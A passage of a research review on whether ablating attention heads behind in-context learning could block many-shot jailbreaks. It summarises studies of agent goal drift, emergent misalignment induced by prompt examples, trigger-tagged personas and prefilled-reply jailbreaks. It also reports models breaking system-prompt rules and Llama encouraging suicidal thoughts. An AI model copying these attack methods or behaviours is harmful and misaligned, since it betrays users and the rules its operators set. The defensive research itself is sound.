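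The researchers then chose one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model take it over for 10 more quarters. Many of the newer models now drifted too. The table compares this with two other tests. In one, the agent worked towards profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. In the other, a user message contradicted the goal in the system prompt, with no history or outside pressure. The "thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.

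| Model | Takes over a drifted history | New goal in the system prompt | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Keeps to its goal | Adopts it | Follows the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Keeps to its goal | Adopts it | Follows the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Next best at following the system prompt |
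| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Adopts it | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually identifies its goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts it | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifts to some extent | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually identifies its goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts it | Does better than the standard version |

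Qwen3-235B is the clearest case of an agent following a pattern of behaviour. It mostly obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted that prompt, but it continued another agent's drift and kept pursuing its own old goal after the system prompt changed. Removing its ability to learn from examples might have prevented both failures. However, messages arguing for the old goal were still arriving after the change, so the examples were not the only possible cause. The Gemini models usually changed goals after one contrary instruction from the user, so a goal can also shift without any examples.

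Part of the inherited drift may come from the way Menon and colleagues measured it. Their score depends on what the agent holds at each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right investments − wrong investments) / total budget

An agent that takes over a portfolio full of the wrong shares therefore starts with a high score, whatever it learned from the history, and the score stays high until it sells them. In a version of the takeover with a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its score back to zero within 10 quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. In the takeover under pressure, GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the system prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. Disabling in-context learning would not fix an unclear instruction,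 and the agent would still need to read its goal from the context.

The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in a hospital emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after a run with pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift notably.

These simulations show that drift is possible, but they can't show how often it happens in deployment. The agents had to choose between two opposed goals, and messages pushed them towards the wrong one. The takeover under pressure began from a single history, which the researchers picked because it contained drift.

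### Drift from arguments and conversation

Comments in code can make programming agents drift from their instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks and a rule in the system prompt, then added comments to the code that argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini broke this rule more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. Another rule told the agent to pass on user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule without the hostile comments, but broke it almost every time with them.

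That comparison suggests the comments caused the drift, and a model without in-context learning would still read them. The agent's own violations also accumulated in its context and might have served as examples, which could explain part of the increase over time. Saebo and colleagues say their causal analysis is too limited to determine the causes with confidence. Most of the drift was towards security and privacy, values the models already favoured. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which abandoned a privacy rule when comments argued that the data would be more useful without it.

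Ordinary conversation can shift a model's character as well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal representations of three open models as they played 275 roles. They subtracted the average representation of the roles from that of the model's normal behaviour to get a direction that measures how far a model is acting as its usual assistant. Programming and practical questions kept the models close to their usual assistant behaviour, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

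Nobody gave the models examples of this behaviour. Llama's own earlier replies could have acted as examples once it started to drift, but they don't explain why it started, or why the subject of the conversation made such a difference. A model without in-context learning would still have to respond to what the user told it, so it would probably remain vulnerable.

### The same harmful answers as examples and as documents

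None of these experiments presented the same material once as behaviour and once as information, but research on emergent misalignment has. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning can. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin and colleagues explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

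Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful text has this effect by itself or only when the prompt is set up for the model to continue it. They put the same eight reckless answers to questions about money into two versions of a prompt. In one, the answers appeared as an assistant's replies to users, followed by a space for the next reply. In the other, they appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 other questions, most on unrelated subjects, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of answers.

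Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned responses 30.6% of the time after the examples and 0.6% after the documents. With advice about extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Both gaps barely shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. Another AI model judged the responses, but human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each response found a similar gap.

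Further tests with one set of financial answers varied the presentation:

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| As an assistant's replies, with a space for the next one | 37.5% |
| As document excerpts | 0% |
| As questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| As a log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| As the same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
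| As document excerpts, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

This is some of the best evidence that a defender could separate a model's ability to learn from examples from its ability to read the context. Gemini had the same harmful advice in its context both times, but it adopted the attitude behind the advice only when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Removing the ability to learn from examples would probably have prevented most of that shift. It might also block attacks that add an instruction, because a model has to work out a text's style before it can continue the text.

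Disabling a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt would not stop someone from changing its character with a plain description, because the model only needs to read the description and act on it. When Liu and colleagues removed the answers and just described a misaligned persona, Gemini gave misaligned responses 68.8% of the time in the financial version and 42.2% in the sports version. A developer could protect against this by training the model to refuse such roles, or by marking outside text as untrusted evidence.

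The experiments also don't identify a component to remove. In a different model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a direction in the representations that corresponded to harmful content combined with an instruction to continue. Pushing the representations along that direction did not make the model coherently misaligned, and pushing them the opposite way reduced misalignment no more clearly than pushing them along unrelated directions.

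Gemini's misalignment also did not follow the many-shot power law. In the financial version, it fell from about 41% with two examples to about 8% with 64, as the model began to refuse. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so something other than the number of examples may have caused the decline. But if two examples can be enough to cause misalignment, a defence that only makes each added example less effective may offer little protection.

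Other models were much less susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses to 10.9% of questions after the financial examples and none after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap with examples of false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses in either version. However, with only 32 responses for each version, the test could have missed a rate of several per cent. Several smaller open models showed no consistent gap, some of them even with 128 examples. All of these models can learn in context, so a model can apparently keep that ability and still resist this kind of manipulation.

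Grok's behaviour depended on where the harmful answers seemed to come from. When the researchers told it to continue the pattern of its own earlier financial replies, it gave misaligned responses 35.2% of the time. When the same text appeared as the output of a software tool, the rate was 1.0%. Gemini was vulnerable in both cases, at 52.4% and 44.8%. Agents built on some models may therefore be more likely to adopt bad behaviour from a history presented as their own than from the same text returned by a tool.

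### Characters inferred from biographical facts

Examples can change a model's character even when each one is harmless. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes prompts containing question-answer pairs about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written in the first person and without his name. After about six pairs, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity about 90% of the time when it had enough facts, but its alignment fell less.

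The change of identity followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then sudden, then level. Bigelow and colleagues' model of belief updating predicts this shape, but their experiments used personality questions, balanced so that the trait called for "yes" on half of them and "no" on the other half. The language model could not succeed by repeating the most common answer, so it had to work out the trait. Removing the ability to learn from examples should prevent that kind of shift.

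The outcome is less certain with biographical facts, because each example also states something about the speaker. A model that could only read its context might still identify someone born in Austria near the German border with the habits described. In the comments under the post, a reader who tried a similar prompt reported that Llama sometimes described the person instead of speaking as him. One of the researchers replied that they had seen the same thing, and that a persona brought on by examples is "largely role-play".

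In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied the method to 15 historical characters, from Charles Darwin to an unnamed Athenian chronicler. On average, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in 10% of its responses after six facts and 50% after 32. The rate was between 80% and 100% for more famous characters and zero for some obscure ones, so the figure of six facts for Hitler is not typical. A system prompt telling the model who to be made it adopt the identity 100% of the time without any examples, and a model with no in-context learning could still follow that instruction.

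Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a persona changes what the model treats as true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to tell true statements from false ones. Facts in the prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on how the probe scored the character's outdated beliefs. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect. It moved the scores of some false statements about historical atrocities 0.28 of the way from the model's typical score for false statements to its typical score for true ones, compared with 0.05 for outdated beliefs after fine-tuning on a historical persona. They did not test emergent misalignment from examples, so it is unclear whether the shift that Liu and colleagues measured would also have little effect on the probe's scores, though dangerous advice is no safer for users if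 it does.

In another experiment from *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, the researchers put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with untagged replies from an ordinary assistant. Llama then took on Hitler's identity almost every time a question had the tags, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it did not. When the researchers moved the tags to the assistant's replies, the effect reversed. This result is harder to explain by reading alone, because the facts in the prompt were the same for both kinds of question. The model must have learned from the examples when to apply them. Without in-context learning, an attacker would have to state that rule openly, which might make it easier to detect.

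Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds in a prompt produced essentially no change in the model's character, although earlier research found that fine-tuning on such material did. The researchers suggest that a prompt can bring out only a character that the model learned well in pretraining. If so, prompting can't produce every change that fine-tuning can.

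In-context learning can also counteract a bad character. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with examples of ordinary replies from an AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the examples restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, they restored only 14%. In the less heavily trained versions, the first few examples strengthened the persona, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data.

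The result also depended on the format when the researchers fine-tuned a model to adopt the persona only in response to a tag. Contrary examples with the tag reduced its identification as Hitler from 60% to zero, while contrary examples without the tag raised it to 72%. Disabling in-context learning would remove this way of correcting a model without retraining it, but would also prevent users from strengthening the persona by accident.

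## Which attention heads in-context learning needs

A developer who wants to disable in-context learning needs to know which components of the model produce it. Most research has focused on attention heads. Researchers score every head for a certain kind of behaviour, ablate the heads with the highest scores, and check whether examples in the prompt still help the model. The tasks are harmless, such as sorting word pairs or giving antonyms, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

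### The induction circuit

An induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a prompt reads "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with each word as one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one. The representation of "Lovelace" now also contains the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the last token, the second "Ada", with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "Lovelace".
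3. The induction head copies information about "Lovelace" to the last position, which makes "Lovelace" a likelier next token.

The circuit works whatever the tokens mean, so researchers can look for induction heads with random text, which a model cannot predict from its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They scored each head a by its attention weights, which are the shares of its attention that go to each earlier token:

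S_I(a) = Σ a(r′_i → r_(i+1)), summed over i = 1 to 50

Here r_i is the i-th token in the first copy and r′_i is the same token in the second copy. The term a(r′_i → r_(i+1)) is the attention weight from r′_i to the token that followed r_i. The score measures how much the head attends to the token that would come next if the text repeated itself. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

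*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that copied random text and also matched text by meaning. Matching by meaning matters for many-shot attacks because the answer that the attacker wants is not in the prompt, so heads that could only repeat text word for word would explain little of such an attack. One of the heads helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lists where each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination. To predict the next number, it tended to attend to the numbers on earlier lines of the same type. The researchers chose these few examples by hand, so the examples show what such heads can do but not how much of in-context learning depends on them.

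### Function vectors

The second mechanism carries information about the task instead of a particular token. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) located it by spoiling prompts and then repairing them. Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs of antonyms and ends with a new word. If a researcher shuffles the answers among the ten pairs, the model can no longer infer the task, and the correct antonym becomes less likely. The researcher then runs the shuffled prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's average output on intact antonym prompts. If the correct answer becomes likelier, the head carries information about the task. The score is the size of the improvement:

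S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the correct answer, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives y. The expression a := ā_t replaces the output of head a with its average output for task t. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffle and 0.20 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these average outputs over the highest-scoring heads. Adding it to a model's representations while the model processes another prompt often makes the model perform the task, even without useful examples of it. When Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled prompts, most of their models recovered most of the accuracy they had on intact prompts.

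This mechanism is perhaps a more likely basis for a many-shot attack than copying. The examples in an attack would produce a compact signal to comply, which the model would apply to a new request. However, the function-vector experiments did not look for such a signal.

### Early evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on ordinary text as the fall in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the token that comes next, so a larger fall means that the model benefits more from the earlier text. In models of every size with at least two layers, most of this benefit appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Models with one layer cannot build the two-step circuit and did not show the same improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single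 layer could build the circuit, one-layer models showed the improvement too.

Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads in small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their large models, and they describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational.

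In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They invented classification tasks that the models could not do without examples. In some, the model had to label strings of letters as "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

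They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, which in Llama is about 10 or 31 heads out of 1,024. With 1% removed, the largest drop in accuracy was Llama's on strings like "X H X H", from 91.3% to 59.7%. With 3% removed, the largest drop was 39.8 percentage points. Ablating a random 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy by at most 5.8 points on the two-label tasks. Ablating the 1% with the highest induction scores lowered InternLM2's accuracy on these tasks by at most 18.2 points, less than Llama's.

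The accuracy at five and ten examples roughly shows how ablation affects the rate of learning. The table shows two of the tasks for Llama.

| Task | Induction heads removed | Accuracy with 5 examples | Accuracy with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings like "V D D D" | None | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| | 1% | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| | 3% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Word pairs | None | 83.1% | 99.4% |
| | 1% | 72.1% | 96.2% |
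| | 3% | 51.6% | 69.4% |

With 3% of the heads removed, five more examples made almost no difference on the letter strings, which is what a defender would want. On the word pairs, accuracy still rose from near chance to 69.4%, and with 1% removed it nearly matched the intact model's. In InternLM2, it rose from 61.5% to 89.1% on the word pairs even with 3% removed. Ablation seems to have slowed learning on that task without stopping it, so an attacker could perhaps compensate with a longer prompt. Crosbie and Shutova used no more than 20 examples on any task, so we can't tell from their results what hundreds would have done.

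### Separating the two kinds of head

Neither of these studies checked whether the induction heads it removed were also carrying function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family of research models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing heads. Each task had 100 prompts with ten examples each. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, highest-scoring first, by replacing each head's output with its average.

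Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Removing a large group of induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

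In the first round of ablations, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. In the second round, when Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind of head, they kept the top 2% of the other kind. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, but removing induction heads now had little effect. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it had about the same effect as removing random heads. The difference between the two kinds grew with model size, and in the smallest model their effects were similar.

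These results suggest that much of the damage in earlier experiments came from heads that did both jobs. Crosbie and Shutova have some evidence against this explanation. In one experiment, they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy usually fell about as much as when they removed the heads completely, and in InternLM2 it often fell further, which suggests that the matching itself matters. However, on the letter strings, the blocked tokens were the examples' labels, the colons and the line breaks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the heads that carry function vectors also attend mainly to the examples' answers, so blocking that attention could have disabled both mechanisms.

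The choice of tasks may explain the rest of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label always appeared somewhere in the prompt, so a model could succeed by finding the most similar example and copying its label. Copying does not work when the model has to produce an antonym that is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that contained examples, so the ablated head still supplied whatever those prompts had in common. They got similar results when they replaced the outputs with zeros, so the choice of average did not distort their comparison. But it could matter for a defence, because many-shot attack prompts all show the assistant complying. If a developer averaged a head's output over such prompts, the ablated head might keep passing on a signal to comply. An average over ordinary text would be safer.

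It is also unclear how far the results apply to deployed chatbots. Pythia and GPT-2 have had no safety training that many-shot examples could undo, and the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters. Function-vector scores were very low in Llama 2, and Yin and Steinhardt could not explain why, so the score may not identify the heads that in-context learning needs in every type of model.

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but none change in the other direction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If they are right, training that suppresses copying might weaken function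 vectors too, although Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive tasks survived such training.

### Why the older measure misled

Yin and Steinhardt also applied Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, to their ablated models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, which is the opposite of what they found with the other measure.

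One reason is that ordinary text repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs. Once a model has induction heads, it predicts the later parts of the name much better. Copying names and phrases lowers the loss late in a text, even when the text contains no task to learn.

The other reason is that the measure is a difference between two positions. If an ablation raised the loss by the same amount at the 50th and the 500th token, the model would be worse at predicting text but its score would not change. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on models of about 3 billion parameters and recorded the loss at each position in a set of web documents. Removing function-vector heads did damage from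 early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing as the text went on. The measure therefore detects the growing damage but misses most of the constant damage.

A large drop on the older measure would therefore be weak evidence that a defence had stopped a model from learning from examples. The model might have lost mainly its ability to reuse names and phrases from the text, which is closer to reading the context than to learning from examples.

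Kapl and colleagues also found that the importance of each kind of head depends on how developers build the model. They compared a standard model with two others. One began training with four layers and grew by duplicating layers, while the other ran one block of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, but the two unusual models depended more on induction heads than the standard one did. In the model that grew, the 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original layers. A developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new architecture, because the same kind of head might not matter as much.

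### Back-up and opposition among heads

Ablation can make an important head look unimportant if other heads do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows this in small two-layer models. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a third image to label, and the trained model was right 99.99% of the time. Its second layer had eight heads, all of which behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest one left the accuracy at about 98%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Accuracy was also about 98% when only the strongest head was kept, so either the strongest head or the other seven together could do the task almost as well as all eight.

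The same problem occurs in a real language model. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured copying in the smallest GPT-2 by how much lower the loss was on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first. Removing the five heads that behave most clearly like induction heads eliminated 60.8% of this difference. He then used the model's weights to identify a group of 30 heads, including those five, that were well placed to pass information to one another. Removing all 30 eliminated 94.7%, compared with about 2% for random groups of the same size. Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect when he removed them one at a time. He had to remove about a fifth of the model's 144 heads to eliminate nearly all copying.

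In-context learning also involves feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested several small models by removing the strongest induction head and, in a separate test, the feed-forward block in the same layer. Removing the block damaged copying about as much as removing the head, and sometimes more.

Some heads help induction heads choose between several possible matches. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, for example, the next "San" has two earlier continuations. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied such choices in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using artificial sequences in which the next token depended on the tokens before the current one. They found "context-matching heads", which carry information about those earlier tokens. When they removed one of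 these heads from Qwen2.5 1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right one.

When Saanum and colleagues removed all the context-matching heads, the models' predictions became much less accurate. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen models to guessing, but the largest, with 3 billion parameters, still did better than chance. Other components of that model could apparently do some of what the induction heads do.

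In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified another group, which they call denoising heads. They argue that a model without examples represents a question in a way that suits many tasks at once. Given a politician's name and the word "label", it might answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". Examples help it discard information irrelevant to the task. The researchers found denoising heads by looking for heads whose removal reduced the share of task-related information in the model's representations, and these rarely overlapped with induction heads.

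The effect of removing these heads depended on whether a model could copy the answer. The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks with eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | Correct label in the examples? | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
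| Qwen2.5 3B | No | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |

A many-shot attack resembles the second case more than the first, because the harmful answer does not appear among the examples. However, Cho and colleagues found no sign of this mechanism when each question had its own answer, as with countries and their capitals. They think it applies to tasks that sort many inputs into a few categories. Deciding whether to refuse may be such a task, but writing the harmful answer is not.

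A defender who removes attention heads could make a model better at learning from examples. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four examples of a hidden rule about pairs of numbers and examined the heads that were sensitive to the examples' labels. Some of these heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct answer, while others, which he calls cancellers, opposed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every test, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

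Writers and cancellers can also hide each other's effects. In the smallest model, removing the writers for one type of rule reduced the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, while removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no average effect. The direction of a head's effect can also depend on the task. One group of heads opposed the correct answer on a number rule but supported it when the examples showed antonyms. Heads that oppose learning on a harmless test might therefore support it during an attack, or the reverse, so a developer could not safely rely on harmless tasks alone to choose which heads to remove.

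### Effects on zero-shot answers and ordinary text

Crosbie and Shutova provide the most useful evidence on collateral loss because they tested the ablated models with and without examples. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on six standard language tasks before and after they removed 3% of its heads, chosen by induction score.

| Task | No examples, before | No examples, after | Ten examples, before | Ten examples, after |
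|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a passage | 78% | 76% | 80% | 70% |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 71% | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 53% | 51% | 75% | 60% |
| Comparing the meanings of a word | 51% | 51% | 62% | 56% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 92% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Detecting hate speech | 70% | 67% | 80% | 81% |

Zero-shot accuracy never fell by more than about 5 points, while accuracy with ten examples fell by up to 14. The first two tasks require the model to read a text in the prompt, so it seems to have kept at least some of its ability to read the context after these heads were removed. But the texts were only about a paragraph long, and Llama may have already known some of the answers. The ablated model did worse with ten examples than with none on the first task, but the examples helped as much as before on the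 hate speech task.

On film reviews labelled "Positive" and "Negative", the ablation made little difference because Llama could already judge sentiment without examples. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant, and the ablation reduced its accuracy with ten examples from 94% to about 71%. Models can also comply with requests without learning how from examples, so an attack may not depend on the part of in-context learning that this ablation damaged most.

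Cho and colleagues found a further sign that a model handles examples and instructions differently. When they gave a model a written instruction instead of examples, its accuracy rose well above the level with neither, but its representations barely changed and showed little of the filtering that examples produced. A defender might therefore be able to block the filtering and still have a model that follows instructions. However, the researchers' ablations used prompts with eight examples, so they don't show whether a model without denoising heads would still follow an instruction.

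The side effects of removing function-vector heads are less clear, although few-shot accuracy depends most on these heads. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy with ten examples and the fall in loss between two positions, but did not report zero-shot accuracy after ablation. No other study of these heads appears to report it. A drop in few-shot accuracy could therefore mean that a model had stopped learning from examples, or that it had become worse at the tasks in general.

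The results on ordinary text suggest that general damage is part of the explanation. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads, chosen by function-vector score, their models became worse at predicting web documents, which are not lists of examples. In the standard model, this did more damage than removing the same share of induction heads. The heads a defender has most reason to remove may therefore also matter more than induction heads for the model's other abilities.

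Richard Wang tried to stop copying without removing any heads. He deleted two directions, which seemed to carry information about token position, from the representations that all the components share. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, this removed between 82% and 96% of the benefit from copying, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7. An increase of 1.3 typically cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a quarter of what it was, and an increase of 9.7 cuts it to about one sixteen-thousandth. Deleting two random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from deleting the particular directions that copying depends on.

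## Removing or damping attention heads to stop jailbreaks

Researchers have removed or weakened attention heads to stop several kinds of jailbreak, but apparently not many-shot jailbreaks. These experiments come closer to testing the proposal than ablation on harmless tasks does, because they measure how often a model answers harmful requests. But a head that helps one jailbreak succeed may play no part in learning from examples.

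### Continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* studied a short jailbreak that contains no examples. The attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". The models usually refused when these words were part of the user's message, but often continued the answer when the attacker moved them to the start of the assistant's reply. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text and its safety training.

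The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find the heads involved, they ran both versions of a prompt and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. Only a few heads, in the middle and later layers, changed the model's predictions much. They then zeroed the ten most influential heads one at a time. They called a head a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often without it, and a safety head if the attack succeeded more often.

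The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Llama 2 with its continuation heads zeroed. The three sets of harmful requests are public.

| Requests | No heads zeroed | One continuation head | Three continuation heads | Three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 16.0% | 14.8% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26% | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58% | 46% | 44% | 58% |

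Zeroing three heads prevented 23% to 30% of the otherwise successful attacks. On the two smaller sets, most of the reduction came from the first head, so it is unclear whether zeroing many more would have stopped the attack. Some reduction was guaranteed because the researchers had defined continuation heads by this effect and measured it on the same requests.

Strengthening refusal worked better. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 16%. But in a many-shot attack, stronger refusal might only raise the intercept, as ordinary safety training does.

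### Head competition steering

The researchers then combined the two groups of heads in a method they call head competition steering. For each new token, the model processes the text three times: once normally, once with the output of the safety heads tripled, and once with the output of the continuation heads tripled. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the network would normally convert into a probability. The method combines the scores:

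z_HCS = z_base + α (z_safety − z_cont)

Here z_base, z_safety and z_cont are the logits from the normal, safety and continuation runs, and α (unrelated to the exponent of the many-shot power law) sets the strength of the steering. Suppose α is 2, and a word that would begin a refusal scores 2 in the normal run, 3 in the safety run and 1 in the continuation run. Its combined score is 6. A word that would continue the harmful answer scores 4, 3 and 5 in the same runs, so its combined score is 0. The model now refuses, although the harmful word scored higher in the normal run.

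The next table compares attack success with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Model and version | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Steered | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Steered with random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Trained to imitate steering | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
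| Qwen2.5 7B, unmodified | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Steered | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| Steered with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Trained to imitate steering | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

Steering prevented far more attacks than zeroing did. It also made Qwen noticeably worse at following instructions, which is one way of using the context. Steering with random heads caused about two thirds as much loss, so much of the damage probably came from the way the method combines the three runs. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of each model to imitate the steered answers, and these copies kept nearly all of the protection with almost no side effects. But their protection comes from changed weights, so this result isn't evidence about the effects of intervening on heads.

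These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose α by comparing results on the same two sets of requests used in the final test. They also generated only 32 tokens of each answer, so a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the instructions could have been counted as safe. They did not test whether the steered models could still learn from examples.

Developers who sort heads by their effect on attacks also can't assume that heads with the same label do the same thing in every model. In another test, the researchers asked the models to judge whether a request was harmful instead of answering it. Multiplying the output of safety heads by five raised Llama's detection rate from 89.0% to 96.2% but lowered Qwen's from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that these heads mainly help Llama recognise harm and Qwen refuse requests.

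### Possible overlap with the heads for in-context learning

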